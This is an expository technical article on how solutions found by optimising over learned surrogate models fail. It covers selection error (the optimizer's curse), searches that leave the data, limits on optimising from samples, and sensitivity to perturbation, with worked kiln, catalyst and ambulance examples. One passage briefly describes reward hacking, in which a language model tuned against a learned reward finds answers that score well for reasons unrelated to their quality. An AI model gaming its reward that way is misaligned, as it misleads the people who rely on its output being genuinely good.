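# Robustness of solutions found by optimising over a learned model

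## What it means to optimise over a learned model

Optimisation over a learned model is a way of choosing something, such as an alloy recipe, a drug regimen or the design of a neural network, when testing the options is slow or expensive. Someone trains a statistical model on the results of past trials, and a search program then looks for the option with the best predicted result. The model is called a *surrogate* because it takes the place of the true evaluation. Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, call the true evaluation the *oracle*, and their examples include laboratory synthesis, first-principles simulation and training a neural network in full. A human judgement can also be an oracle.

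The search returns a solution and a prediction of how good it is. The solution is robust if it keeps most of its value when something differs slightly from what the search assumed. For example, an oven may run hot, the training data may contain a few bad measurements, or customers may change their habits. Writers use "robust" for all of these cases, which causes a lot of confusion because a solution can be robust to one and very fragile to another.

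### Fitting, then searching

Write x for an input and f(x) for its true value, where higher is better. The data are N inputs xᵢ with their measured values yᵢ. In the first step the modeller fits a surrogate f̂ to these pairs, usually by choosing the parameters that make the average squared error as small as possible:

(1/N) Σ (f̂(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

The second step is a search for the input that maximises f̂. For models with smooth outputs, such as most neural networks, the common tool is gradient ascent. The gradient of a function at a point is the list of its slopes in each input direction, and it points towards the steepest increase. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Model-Based Optimization*, a review of the field, write the search as a repeated small step uphill on the surrogate:

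xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + η ∇f̂(xₜ)

Here ∇f̂ is the gradient and η sets the step size. The search stops after a fixed number of steps, and the last x is the candidate solution.

Some surrogates need a different search method. A regression tree predicts one constant value for each region of the input space, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives gradient ascent no direction to follow. An integer-programming solver can optimise over the tree instead, with the tree's splits written as linear constraints. If the candidates form a finite list, the program can score them all and take the top one. In every case the result is the surrogate optimum x̂, the input with the highest predicted value among those searched. This input may not maximise f̂ overall, because gradient ascent can stop on a lower peak.

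Modellers often judge the first step by R-squared, the share of the variation in the measured values that the predictions account for. An R-squared of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means doing no better than predicting the average. R-squared is a poor guide to the second step. Ma and Zhao prove that the top-scoring candidate can be the worst one available even when R-squared is arbitrarily close to 1. The top candidate can also be the best one when R-squared is hugely negative, for example if the surrogate adds a million to every true value. These constructed examples do not show how often a good fit leads to a bad choice in practice, but they do prove that a high R-squared does not guarantee a good one. The search also tends to land on inputs that the surrogate overestimates, an effect called selection error here.

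### Three cases

In materials design, the input is a composition or a crystal structure, and the oracle is synthesis and measurement. Ma and Zhao recount the largest campaign of this kind to date, in which researchers screened millions of candidate crystals by predicted stability. An autonomous laboratory worked from the rankings and reported dozens of new compounds within weeks. Independent researchers re-examined the evidence and concluded that most of the reported compounds were misidentified or already known. Misidentification is at least partly a fault in the laboratory's analysis, so the episode is a warning about the whole pipeline, not just the surrogate.

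In *Mixed-Integer Optimization with Constraint Learning*, Maragno, Wiberg and colleagues (2021) consider choosing a cancer treatment regimen under a limit on toxicity. No formula links regimen to toxicity, so they fit models to data on both and place the fitted models inside the optimisation problem. They separate the decision x (the regimen) from the context w (facts that the doctor cannot choose) and the outcome y. Similarly, for a shop that sets a price using a model of demand, x is the price, w includes the season and y is sales. In the cancer example, the fitted model supplies a constraint, so an error in it is more serious than some lost value because the regimen may exceed the toxicity limit.

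The third case is a language model tuned against a learned reward. People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict which answer people will prefer. The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. The reward model is the surrogate and human judgement is the oracle. When the tuning finds answers that score well for reasons unrelated to their quality, researchers call it reward hacking. Kim and colleagues call the corresponding failure in scientific and engineering design "objective hacking".

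### The nominal problem and the robust problem

The search described so far solves the nominal problem, in which everything is exactly as the model has it:

maximise f̂(x) over all allowed x

Suppose now that nobody can realise x exactly. The user asks for x and gets x + δ, where δ is the implementation error. To say how large δ may be one needs a norm, which is a measure of the length of a vector, such as ordinary straight-line distance or the largest change in any single coordinate. With a limit ε on the length, the robust problem is:

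maximise, over all allowed x, the lowest value of f̂(x + δ) for any δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The set of allowed δ is the perturbation set, the lowest value within it is the worst-case value, and the x that solves the problem is the robust optimum. *ARRTOC* (2023), a paper on choosing set-points for control systems, illustrates with a one-dimensional picture how the nominal and robust optima differ. The worst-case value is much worse than the nominal value at the nominal optimum, but close to it at the robust optimum.

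In an invented example, a ceramics firm chooses a firing temperature using a surrogate that predicts strength in megapascals. The surrogate's predictions have two peaks. The kiln can be off by up to 10 °C in either direction, and around each peak the predicted strength is lowest at the ends of that range.

| Setting | Predicted strength | Predicted, 10 °C off | True strength | True, 10 °C off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
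| 1,240 °C | 100 | 60 | 70 | 68 |
| 1,180 °C | 92 | 88 | 55 | 51 |

The firm has only the two columns of predictions. The nominal problem gives 1,240 °C. The robust problem gives 1,180 °C, because a worst case of 88 is better than a worst case of 60. The firm gives up 8 megapascals of predicted strength for this protection.

The Lipschitz constant L of a function measures how steep it can be. A perturbation of length ε changes the function's value by at most Lε. The surrogate in the example drops 40 megapascals in 10 degrees, so its L is at least 4 megapascals per degree. A small L for f̂ would mean that small perturbations change the predictions little, but it would not limit how steep f can be.

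That gap between f̂ and f is easy to lose sight of. There are two falls to measure when x̂ moves by δ:

predicted fall = f̂(x̂) − f̂(x̂ + δ)

true fall = f(x̂) − f(x̂ + δ)

Let e(x) = f̂(x) − f(x) be the surrogate's error at x. Subtracting the second line from the first leaves e(x̂) − e(x̂ + δ), so the two falls differ only by the change in error between the two points, and an equal error at both points cancels out. At 1,180 °C the predicted and true falls are both 4, which looks like an excellent result, but the ceramic is 37 megapascals weaker than predicted at both temperatures. At 1,240 °C the predicted fall is 40 and the true fall is 2, because the narrow peak existed only in the model. The firm that chose the robust optimum ended up with the weaker product, and perturbing the input on the surrogate could not have revealed this.

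The firm could maximise average strength instead of worst-case strength if it knew how likely each deviation from the kiln's setting was. Kruisselbrink (2012), in *Evolution strategies for robust optimization*, distinguishes this kind of uncertainty from the kind where only the range is known. If the kiln were nearly always within a degree of its setting, 1,240 °C could have the best average on the surrogate's figures. Outside engineering, the perturbation set also takes some thought. Two paragraphs of text have no obvious distance between them, as two temperatures do, so for the language model someone has to decide what counts as a small change, perhaps a paraphrase that keeps the meaning.

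### Four things that can change

A solution x̂ is robust to implementation error if f(x̂ + δ) stays close to f(x̂) for every δ in the perturbation set. This definition covers only changes to the decision, but three other things can change while the decision stays fixed.

One thing that can change is the data or context that the problem takes as given, such as a patient's test results or the limit in a constraint. If the clinic misreads a kidney test, the search finds the best regimen for the wrong result. Such a data perturbation alters the problem, and the altered problem may have a different solution. People use "robust" in two ways here. Some keep the old decision and measure how much value it loses under the corrected data, while others solve the problem again and measure how far the solution has moved. These measures can disagree. If two very different regimens are about equally good,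 a tiny correction can move the solution from one to the other, even though keeping the old regimen would lose almost no value. The loss of value is the measure that matters for the patient.

The surrogate can change too. If the modeller trains it on another sample of data, or with another random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training), its weights change and x̂ usually moves, although the true value of any given x stays the same. Robustness to the model means that other surrogates that the data support equally well would also give x̂ a high value. The modeller can check this with an ensemble, which is a group of models trained for the same task on different samples, with different seeds or by different methods. Maragno and colleagues resample the training data, fit a model to each sample and require the solution to respect the learned limit across the group, with a parameter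 that sets how strict the requirement is. However, models that learn from the same measurements can share the same mistake, so agreement within an ensemble is weaker evidence than it looks.

Finally, the world can change after deployment. For example, the clay may come from a new supplier, or a competitor may cut its prices. The decision and the surrogate stay the same, but f changes. A solution is robust to this if its value stays high under the new f. Kruisselbrink writes the true value as f(x, α), where α is a condition that the modeller assumed was constant but that varies. A distribution shift occurs when conditions in use differ from those behind the training data. Ma and Zhao conclude that trust in a surrogate applies only to one model, one task and one deployment, and that it no longer holds once someone retrains the model or conditions drift.

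The borders between these categories depend partly on how the model is set up. Stinstra and den Hertog (2005), in *Robust Optimization Using Computer Experiments*, count humidity during production as a kind of implementation error, provided that humidity is an input to the model. If it is not an input, a change in humidity is a change in the world that the model cannot represent.

Their paper is also the clearest demonstration that protection against one change is a different problem from protection against another. They design parts of a television tube with a surrogate that stands in for a simulation, which itself stands in for reality. This gives three errors, and each has its own robust problem (they minimise a cost; here the aim is to maximise a value):

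- For implementation error, maximise the lowest f̂(x + δ) over the perturbation set.
- For the gap between surrogate and simulation, maximise f̂(x) − u(x), where u(x) is an upper estimate of how much f̂ overestimates at x.
- For the gap between simulation and reality, treat the simulated training values as uncertain within stated bounds, and maximise the lowest prediction that f̂ could give after a refit to any values within those bounds.

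A broad peak in a region with few data tolerates errors in the input but is vulnerable to errors in the model. The reverse is true of a narrow peak that the modeller has measured many times. In the kiln example, the predicted result at 1,180 °C was robust to a ten-degree error, but the actual result would have been disappointing at any temperature nearby. If the peak at 1,240 °C had been real, a whole ensemble might have correctly agreed on it, and the kiln's drift would still have ruined the batch. Neither kind of robustness helps if next year's clay fires differently.

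Researchers have tended to study these errors one at a time. Stinstra and den Hertog observed in 2005 that most work on robust design dealt only with implementation error. They knew of no earlier paper on optimisation that was robust to errors in a deterministic simulation, although such errors are often large in practice. Yanıkoğlu, den Hertog and Kleijnen (2013), in *Optimization Using Metamodels*, list environmental factors alongside the same three errors, then concentrate on the environmental factors. This is a reasonable way to make progress on a hard problem, but a claim of robustness is then incomplete unless its author states which change the solution is robust to.

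### With and without new evaluations

It matters a lot whether the user can query the oracle during the search. In the online setting, the user can run some new true evaluations, add them to the data and refit the surrogate before searching again. In the offline setting, the user has only a fixed dataset. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization*, describe an offline method as one that takes the dataset and returns one candidate, or a small batch, for final evaluation, so the oracle is used only after the search is over. *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks* (2026) gives the usual reason for working offline: physical experiments often have too much overhead and too little throughput to run inside a search loop.

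Online and offline optimisation call for nearly opposite ways of handling uncertainty. An online search has reason to visit promising points where the surrogate is unsure, since a bad prediction there uses one evaluation and the result improves the next fit. Offline, no new evaluation can correct the prediction before the choice is made, and Kim and colleagues note that offline methods therefore often avoid uncertain regions. They suggest combining the two by first using the evaluation budget on informative points, then making the final choice offline from the enlarged dataset.

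An online user can check the robustness of x̂ by evaluating it and a few of its neighbours with the oracle, which measures the true fall at those points but uses up evaluations. An offline user can compute the predicted fall as often as they like, but has to infer the true fall.

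## Why the search selects points where the model is wrong

An offline user has only the surrogate's prediction, which is usually too high at x̂. Taking the highest of many predictions favours inputs whose values the model overestimates, even if the model has no overall bias. The search also tends to leave the region that the data cover, and errors outside that region can be much larger.

### The highest of many estimates

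Suppose a chemist is choosing between three compounds that, unknown to her, are equally good. The surrogate's errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ, so each prediction is right on average. The chemist picks the compound with the highest prediction, which here is the one with the largest error. All three errors are negative only one time in eight, so the prediction for the chosen compound is too high seven times in eight. Its average overestimate is 0.85σ.

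For N candidates, let Φ(v) be the probability that a single error is below v standard deviations. The probability that all N errors are below v is Φ(v)ᴺ, and this gives the whole distribution of the largest error. With 100 candidates, the chance that the largest error is below one σ is about 3 in 100 million. The mean of this distribution is the expected selection error:

| Equally good candidates | Expected error at the selected one |
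|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85σ |
| 10 | 1.54σ |
| 100 | 2.51σ |
| 1,000 | 3.24σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86σ |

Smith and Winkler (2006) gave the effect its usual name in *The Optimizer's Curse* and calculated its size for up to ten candidates. They were writing about decision analysis, in which an analyst estimates the value of each option and recommends the one with the highest estimate. They argued that someone who always follows such recommendations should expect to be disappointed on average, even if every estimate is unbiased.

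The error grows slowly with the number of candidates. Ma and Zhao prove that it is at most 2σ√(ln N) if the errors have mean zero and tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, however the errors depend on one another. For equally good candidates with independent normal errors, they also prove a lower bound that grows at the same rate. Screening a million candidates instead of a thousand adds only about 1.6σ to the error. This is fairly reassuring, but it assumes that σ stays the same wherever the search goes.

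The candidates need not be equally good for the effect to appear. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a two-step proof. Let x* be the input with the highest true value. Then

f̂(x̂) − f(x̂) ≥ f̂(x̂) − f(x*) ≥ f̂(x*) − f(x*)

The first step holds because f(x*) is at least f(x̂), and the second because f̂(x̂) is at least f̂(x*). Since x* does not depend on the model's errors, the right-hand side averages zero when predictions are unbiased. The average error at x̂ therefore cannot be negative.

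The expected overestimate shrinks as the options' true values move further apart. Smith and Winkler took three options with true values −Δ, 0 and Δ and errors of standard deviation 1. When Δ is 1, the best option has the highest estimate 73% of the time, but the expected overestimate is still 0.54. When Δ is 3, it is 0.07. These figures come from their *Correction* (2007). The original 2006 figures were too small (0.22 for Δ = 1) because of a mistake in the simulation, so they make the effect seem to fade faster than it does.

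Selecting the highest estimate causes less overestimation when the candidates share errors. Suppose two candidates are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the average overestimate at the selected candidate is a/2. If the errors always match, the two estimates are equal, so choosing between them adds no bias and the average overestimate is zero. A smooth surrogate makes similar errors at neighbouring inputs, so a million closely spaced candidates behave like a much smaller number with independent errors.

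Selection error is also not the same thing as a bad choice. The chemist with three equal compounds could not have chosen better, and her only loss was a broken promise. The loss from choosing badly is the *regret*, f(x*) − f(x̂). Since f̂(x*) cannot exceed f̂(x̂), it follows that

regret ≤ [f(x*) − f̂(x*)] + [f̂(x̂) − f(x̂)]

The regret is at most the model's underestimate at the best input plus its overestimate at the selected input. Errors at all other inputs do not appear in this bound.

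### Correcting the estimate

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as a noisy measurement and combine it with a prior, which is a probability distribution for the true values before anyone sees the estimates. If the true values have mean m and standard deviation τ, and both the prior and the errors are normal, the corrected value is

m + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] × (f̂(x) − m)

The corrected value is the posterior mean, or the expected true value given the estimate. It shrinks every estimate towards m, more strongly when σ is large. The decision maker then picks the option with the highest corrected value. This removes the bias because the posterior mean already accounts for all the estimates, and the estimates determine which option is picked, so learning that an option was picked adds no further information about its true value.

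The correction can change which compound is chosen as well as its predicted score. Suppose past compounds score 50 on average with a standard deviation of 10. Compound A has a prediction of 80 with σ = 10, and compound B has 72 with σ = 5. The corrected values are 65 for A and 67.6 for B, so B is the better choice. If σ were the same for both, the correction would lower both predictions without changing their order.

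The correction depends on the prior. If the true values have a standard deviation of 5, not 10, the right figure for A is 56, and the corrected figure of 65 is still 9 too high. Ben-Haim objects that someone has to supply these distributions, and that it is often unclear where they would come from. One answer is to estimate them from many similar cases. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) does this for collections of experiments, with a shared prior and a separate shrinkage factor for each experiment. *Inference on Winners* instead avoids the prior and constructs confidence intervals that are valid given which option won, for problems such as reporting the effect of the best policy in a randomised trial.

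Some surrogates already correct for selection error. A Gaussian process, a common surrogate in engineering, uses a posterior mean as its prediction, so it has no selection error if its prior is right. But the prior includes an assumption about how smooth f is across the whole input space, which we can test only where we have data.

### A good fit and a bad choice

Ma and Zhao prove that a surrogate can have a nearly perfect R-squared and still lead to the worst possible choice. One wrong prediction can be enough. Suppose that half of 1,000 catalysts give a yield of 80% and the other half give 20%. The surrogate predicts 999 of them exactly but predicts 90% for one of the poor catalysts, so the search selects that one.

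A model might predict the yields of 1,000 catalysts, half of which yield 20% and half 80%, and be exactly right about all but one, which it predicts will yield 90% when the true yield is 20%. The squared errors add up to 70² = 4,900, and the squared deviations of the true yields from their average of 50% add up to 1,000 × 30² = 900,000. R-squared is therefore 1 − 4,900/900,000, or about 0.995. But a search for the highest predicted yield picks the one catalyst the model is wrong about and gets 20%, the lowest yield on the list.

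With 100,000 catalysts and the same single mistake, R-squared rises to 0.99995, but the choice is no better. Testing on a random sample does not help much either, because a sample of 100 from the original 1,000 misses the bad catalyst nine times in ten, and the modeller then sees a perfect fit.

Mean squared error has the same weakness. Suppose one of 100 candidates is worth 10 and the rest are worth 0, and two surrogates each have a mean squared error of 4. The first is too high or too low by 2 on every candidate. It predicts at least 8 for the good candidate and at most 2 for the others, so the search selects the good one. The second is exactly right on 99 candidates but predicts 20 for one of the worthless ones, so the search selects that one instead.

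These are worst cases, but R-squared can also be a weak guide in practice. Ma and Zhao tested 432 surrogates on three tasks for which they knew every true value, and compared each surrogate's R-squared with the regret from using it to choose among 100 candidates. In two tasks the candidates were settings for a learning algorithm, and the rank correlation was between 0.59 and 0.80 in absolute value, which makes R-squared a usable if rough guide there. In the third, the candidates came from the 15,625 neural-network designs in a public benchmark called NAS-Bench-201, and the correlation was only 0.33 to 0.38. The paper is a recent preprint that appeared without public code for its experiments.

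Errors that are rare among the candidates can be common among the selected ones. If a model seriously overestimates a share p of the candidates, the chance of selecting one of them from N random candidates is at most 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. For p = 1% and N = 300, this limit is 95%. How close a surrogate comes to the limit depends on where its errors lie. On one task, Ma and Zhao fitted two linear models by the same recipe, and each seriously overestimated about 25% of candidates. When the models were used to choose from 1,000 candidates, one never selected a seriously overestimated candidate and the other always did.

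### How the search leaves the data

The first mechanism assumes a fixed list of candidates and random errors. The second can arise from a single smooth error, even one that is not random.

Suppose a farm has tried fertiliser doses of 0, 1, 2 and 3 and measured, without noise, gains in yield of 0, 9, 16 and 21. The true gain is 10x − x², which peaks at 25 with a dose of 5. The best straight line through the four points is 1 + 7x, which is wrong by only 1 at each point and has an R-squared of 0.98. A search for the highest predicted gain over doses from 0 to 10 returns 10, where the line predicts 71 and the true gain is zero.

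More trials at doses between 0 and 3 would not help, because the best line would still slope upwards. A test on fresh data from the same range would confirm the good fit. The model is adequate for the doses the farm has tried, but the search applied it to a dose the farm had not tried. The search therefore created its own distribution shift, although nothing about the farm had changed.

Fitting keeps the model's predictions close to the measured values near the data, so a prediction far above the best measured value will usually be somewhere else. A search for high predictions should therefore be expected to lead away from the data. Data are also usually sparse when there are many inputs. If there are 20 settings and each can be high or low, there are about a million combinations, and 10,000 trials cover at most 1% of them.

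Ma and Zhao reproduced the effect by training surrogates only on the worse half of the candidates, which is roughly the data a designer would have if their past designs were mediocre. On one task that involved choosing algorithm settings, a linear model trained this way predicted a score of 0.43 for the candidate it selected, but the true score was 0.34. That gap was 22% of the range of scores, and the regret, or shortfall from the best available score, was 38%. Developers run into the same problem when they optimise a language model too strongly against a learned reward.

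Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization*, separate this source of error from the others. They consider the probability that a surrogate ranks a near-optimal design below a clearly worse one, and prove that it is at most the sum of four terms:

- the ranking error on the training data
- a penalty for the flexibility of the model
- a penalty for the limited size of the sample
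- the mismatch between the training pairs and the pairs that matter, each of which has one near-optimal design and one worse one.

A better fit or more data of the same kind can reduce the first three terms. More of the same data does not change the mismatch, which the paper identifies as the dominant term. The paper also links the error that no offline method can remove to how far the near-optimal designs are from the data.

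They also argue that training a surrogate to rank designs is better than training it to predict values. The theoretical part of their argument compares two upper bounds, but they would need a lower bound on the error of value prediction to settle it. The claim about mismatch does not depend on this comparison.

### What samples cannot reveal

For some classes of problem, no method can avoid the problem of selecting points where the model is wrong by using the same data differently. *The Limitations of Optimization from Samples* (Balkanski et al., 2015) studies what an algorithm can achieve if it sees only random inputs with their true values. The number of samples can grow as any fixed power of the problem's size.

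Their main example is maximum coverage, in which one picks a limited number of sets that together cover as many elements as possible. With access to the true values, a greedy algorithm, which keeps adding the set that helps most, always achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best coverage. Coverage functions are also easy to learn, in the sense that a model can come close to the true value on almost all inputs from the same source as the data. Yet no algorithm can guarantee a better share of the optimum than 2^(−Ω(√log n)), where n measures the size of the problem. This share shrinks towards zero as n grows. (Qian and colleagues print √n in place of √log n, which would be a far stronger result than the one in the original theorem.)

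In a simplified example, a city has 50 neighbourhoods and 1,010 possible sites for ambulance stations. Ten large sites each cover five different neighbourhoods, so together they cover the whole city. The other 1,000 sites are small and cover one neighbourhood each, with 20 small sites per neighbourhood. A planner does not know which sites are large. Her data come from a simulation that opened each site with probability one half and recorded how many neighbourhoods were covered.

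A neighbourhood is without cover only if its large site and all 20 of its small sites are closed. Only about one record in 42,000 shows fewer than 50 neighbourhoods covered, so a model that always predicts 50 is almost perfect on such data. If the planner has money for ten stations, the best ten sites cover all 50 neighbourhoods, while ten random sites usually cover nine or ten. The data contain almost no information about which sites to choose, so no method of analysis can do much better than guessing.

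The planner could have asked for simulations with only ten stations, which would have helped in this example. But the theorem shows that for every distribution of samples, there is some coverage function whose best solution cannot be found from those samples. Qian and colleagues explain that these hard functions depend on a hidden division of the variables into groups. Random samples contain enough information about the groups to predict most values but not enough to find the optimum.

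Balkanski and Singer later proved similar results for two problems that are normally stated as minimisation, and which Qian and colleagues restate. Stated as maximisation, the first is to maximise a supermodular function, for which adding an item to a set is worth at least as much when the set is already larger. The second is to maximise a concave function, whose graph is a single hill. Both are easy to solve with access to the true function. But for some learnable classes of each, with values between 0 and 1, no algorithm can guarantee to come closer than about 0.5 to the maximum from a reasonable number of samples. I find the concave case more surprising, because a concave function has no false peaks.

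 The result holds even if the hill is strongly curved and has a limit on its steepness.

These worst-case results rule out a guarantee for the whole class of problems, but they don't show how often a real problem is this hard. Richer data can also make a guarantee possible. In *Optimization from Structured Samples for Coverage Functions*, Chen and colleagues (2020) use samples that show which elements the sets cover, while those of Balkanski and colleagues show only the total. With this extra information, and under some assumptions about the sampling, an algorithm can guarantee a constant fraction of the optimum. In the ambulance example, a record of which station serves which neighbourhood would immediately identify the large sites.

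### Accuracy along the optimiser's path

If accuracy on average is too weak a condition, accuracy everywhere is more than anyone can expect. Balkanski and colleagues showed that the greedy algorithm keeps its guarantee of about 63% if the model is within a factor of 1 ± 1/n² of the truth at every input, but hardly any learned model meets that standard. Qian and colleagues propose a condition in between, which they call *algorithm-dependent learnability*. It requires that, with high probability,

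(1 − β) f(x) ≤ f̂(x) ≤ (1 + β) f(x)

for every x that the optimiser evaluates when it runs on f̂. The model may be wrong by any amount elsewhere.

They prove that this is sufficient in two settings where the optimiser compares values. One is greedy selection of k items when f has diminishing returns and never falls as items are added. The other is local search, which adds or removes one item at a time, when f has diminishing returns but may fall. For greedy selection, write r = (1 − β)/(1 + β). The guaranteed share of the optimum is

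[(r/k) / (1 − r(1 − 1/k))] × [1 − rᵏ(1 − 1/k)ᵏ]

The formula gives these guarantees:

| Error β along the path | 10 items | 100 items |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65% | 63% |
| 1% | 59% | 31% |
| 5% | 42% | 9% |
| 10% | 30% | 4% |

The guarantee falls quickly because it is multiplied by r once for every item, so small errors compound over a long search. With an error of 5%, which would be excellent in most applications, the guarantee is very weak after 100 items. It is only a lower limit, though, and a real search may do much better.

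For gradient methods, the slopes determine the path, so the condition applies to them instead of the values. Suppose f is concave, the allowed region has diameter D, and the slope of f is never more than G. If the gradient of f̂ is within ζ of the true gradient at each of the T points where the optimiser uses it, the average of those points is at most

(G + ζ)D/√T + ζD

below the maximum. More steps shrink the first term and leave the second alone. With a region 10 units across and a gradient error of 0.1, the guaranteed gap never falls below 1, however long the search runs.

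These theorems are consistent with the impossibility results because the hard problems do not meet the condition. The greedy algorithm begins by evaluating single stations, which actually cover one or five neighbourhoods. The model that always predicts 50 is therefore wrong by a factor of at least ten at the first step.

The conditions are also demanding because the path includes every input the optimiser evaluates, so greedy selection needs accurate values even for the items it rejects. The theorems require f itself to have a helpful shape, such as diminishing returns or a single peak, and do not cover a neural network's search over an irregular landscape. Most importantly, an offline user cannot check the condition, because that would require true values along the path. Qian and colleagues accept this, and say the theory motivates their training method but does not formally imply it. The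 theory is most useful for identifying where the model must be accurate.

### When a wrong model does no harm

Large errors are harmless if they don't change the order of the candidates. Ma and Zhao show that a surrogate's choice is within ε of the best on every possible list of candidates if and only if the surrogate never reverses two candidates whose true values differ by more than ε. (Here ε is a tolerance in value, not the size of a perturbation.) The condition is necessary because, if the surrogate reverses such a pair, it picks the worse candidate from a list of just those two and loses more than ε. It is sufficient because a surrogate that meets it ranks the best candidate on any list above every candidate that is more than ε worse, so it never picks one of those.

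A single search needs less than this, because the surrogate can rank the poor candidates in the wrong order as long as it puts none of them first. If every error is smaller than half the gap between the best candidate and the runner-up, the search still picks the best one. Errors also matter less when candidates are nearly tied. In one of Ma and Zhao's tasks, about a quarter of the candidates were within the tolerance of the optimum, so even a poor surrogate had a good chance of picking an acceptable one.

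The type of model also affects how often the search selects an overestimated candidate. In Ma and Zhao's experiments, random forests and nearest-neighbour models seriously overestimated up to a third of the candidates, but the selected candidate was almost never among them when the list was long. This is probably because these models predict averages of measured values, so their predictions cannot exceed the best measurement. With linear models, which have no such limit, the candidate selected on the network designs was overestimated 95% of the time for lists of 100 and every time for lists of 1,000.

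Preserving the order is enough for choosing x̂, but some decisions depend on the value itself. A doctor with a toxicity limit needs to know the toxicity, and a firm deciding whether to build a factory needs to know the yield. A surrogate that ranks every option correctly can still lead to the wrong decision in both cases.

If f̂ ranks all inputs correctly, it also ranks their worst cases under perturbation correctly, because the lowest prediction within each perturbation set occurs where the true value is lowest. Maximising the worst-case prediction therefore finds the true robust optimum. However, the predicted fall in value under perturbation can still be much larger or smaller than the true fall, because preserving the order of values need not preserve the differences between them.

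## Why a small change can have a large effect

How much the value falls when an input changes depends first on the shape of the function near the solution. If the peak is smooth and broad, a small change lowers the value only slightly. With other shapes the fall is much larger, and it grows when many inputs change together or when the problem's data also change.

### Narrow peaks

At the top of a smooth peak the slope is zero, so a small move costs very little at first. If the peak is inside the allowed region, a move of length ε costs about

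½ λ ε²

where λ is the curvature, the rate at which the slope steepens as the input moves away from the top. In the kiln example, the predicted strength at 1,240 °C falls by 40 megapascals over 10 °C. If the peak is a parabola, λ is 0.8 there, against 0.08 at 1,180 °C.

The loss grows with the square of the error, so a more accurate kiln can change the decision. If the error is limited to 5 °C instead of 10 °C, the predicted worst cases at the two settings are nearly equal, at 90 and 91. With a limit below about 4.7 °C, the narrow peak has the higher worst case.

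With several inputs, the curvature can differ by direction. The worst move follows the direction with the largest curvature, while the average effect of a random move depends on the average curvature. If a design has a curvature of 100 in one direction and zero in the other 99, a move of size ε worsens the objective by at most 50ε², and by 0.5ε² on average if its direction is random.

### A slope that the surrogate does not show

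Applied to the surrogate, this formula gives the predicted fall. It gives the true fall only if x̂ is also a peak of f, and usually it is not. Write g for the gradient of f at x̂. The surrogate is the true function plus the error e, and its own gradient is zero at a smooth interior optimum, so g = −∇e(x̂). Unless the error happens to be level at x̂, the true function slopes there, and

f(x̂ + δ) ≈ f(x̂) + g·δ

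The most harmful change of length ε points directly against the gradient g and lowers the objective by about ε‖g‖. This loss is first-order, so it shrinks in proportion to ε rather than ε².

Suppose another kiln has a predicted curvature of 0.08, but the true strength rises by 1 megapascal per degree at the chosen setting. If the kiln runs 10 °C cold, the predicted fall is 4 megapascals and the true fall is about 10. If it runs 1 °C cold, the predicted fall is 0.04 and the true fall is about 1. The surrogate understates the fall by a larger factor as the temperature error gets smaller, although the fall itself shrinks too.

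On a slope, errors in one direction improve the result. This kiln, for example, makes stronger ceramics when it runs hot. If errors in the two directions are equally likely, the first-order effect averages out to zero, so the slope makes the worst case worse but has little effect on the average.

### Errors that fade over a short distance

The search tends to pick an input that the model overestimates, and it matters how quickly the overestimate fades as the input moves away. A common assumption is that the errors at two inputs a distance d apart have a correlation of

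exp(−d² / 2l²)

where l is the *length scale*. If the errors are normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ, an error of 3σ at x̂ has an expected size of 3σ × exp(−d²/2l²) at a distance d. That is about 1.8σ after a move of l and 0.4σ after a move of 2l.

The prediction falls as the error shrinks away from x̂, even if the true function is flat. Close to x̂, the error alone looks like a peak of curvature 3σ/l², so a surrogate with a short length scale can have a very narrow peak that the true function lacks, like the kiln's at 1,240 °C.

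After a move of a tenth of the length scale l, 99.5% of the expected error remains, so a prediction can be very stable under tiny changes and still be 3σ too high. The calculation assumes that l is known and the same everywhere, which may not hold for a neural network's errors.

### Kinks and tight limits

Many neural networks use units that output zero when their input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged. Such a network is piecewise linear, so its graph consists of flat facets that meet at creases. A tilted facet has no highest point in its interior, so an exact search for the maximum continues to a crease or the edge of the allowed region. It could also stop on a level facet, where small moves don't change the output.

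At a crease, an error of ε reduces the predicted value by sε, where s is the steepness of the facet along which the value falls. If s is 4 megapascals per degree, an error of one degree reduces the value by 4 megapascals, and an error of ten degrees reduces it by 40. A parabola that also falls by 40 megapascals over ten degrees falls by only 0.4 in the first degree. Often the crease exists only because of the network's design and f is smooth there, so the predicted fall is too large for small errors. But a real process can also have a kink, for example at the temperature where a glaze begins to run.

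Limits on the solution have a similar effect, with worse consequences. If a drug's benefit is still rising when the regimen reaches the toxicity limit, the best regimen is at the limit. A slightly lower dose loses some benefit, but a slightly higher one breaks the limit. If errors in the dose are equally likely in both directions, the dose exceeds the limit half the time. With ten such limits and independent errors, all ten hold in only one case in 1,024.

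Optimisation also does nothing to preserve a safety margin that the objective does not reward. *Robust optimization* (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 2002) gives the example of a truss, a frame of thin bars, designed to be as stiff as possible under one load. A different load, only a hundredth as large, made its compliance (a measure of how much it gives) 17 times larger. A second truss, designed to withstand small loads at any of its joints, was only 0.2% less stiff than the first under the original load.

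### Many small changes at once

Consider a score that is linear in n inputs, Σ wᵢxᵢ, and let each input change by at most ε. The worst change moves every input by the full ε in whichever direction lowers the score. All the contributions then have the same sign, and the score falls by

ε Σ |wᵢ|

Now let each input go up or down by ε at random, independently of the others. The average change in the score is zero. The variance from input i is ε²wᵢ², and the variances of independent changes add, so the standard deviation of the total is

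ε √(Σ wᵢ²)

If every weight has the same size w, the worst change in the output is nεw and the typical random change is √n εw. Their ratio is √n, or 100 for 10,000 inputs. The ratio is smaller when the weights are unequal. It is about 80 for 10,000 normally distributed weights, and 1 if only one input has a nonzero weight. If the limit applies to the total length of the input change rather than to each input, the ratio is √n for any weights.

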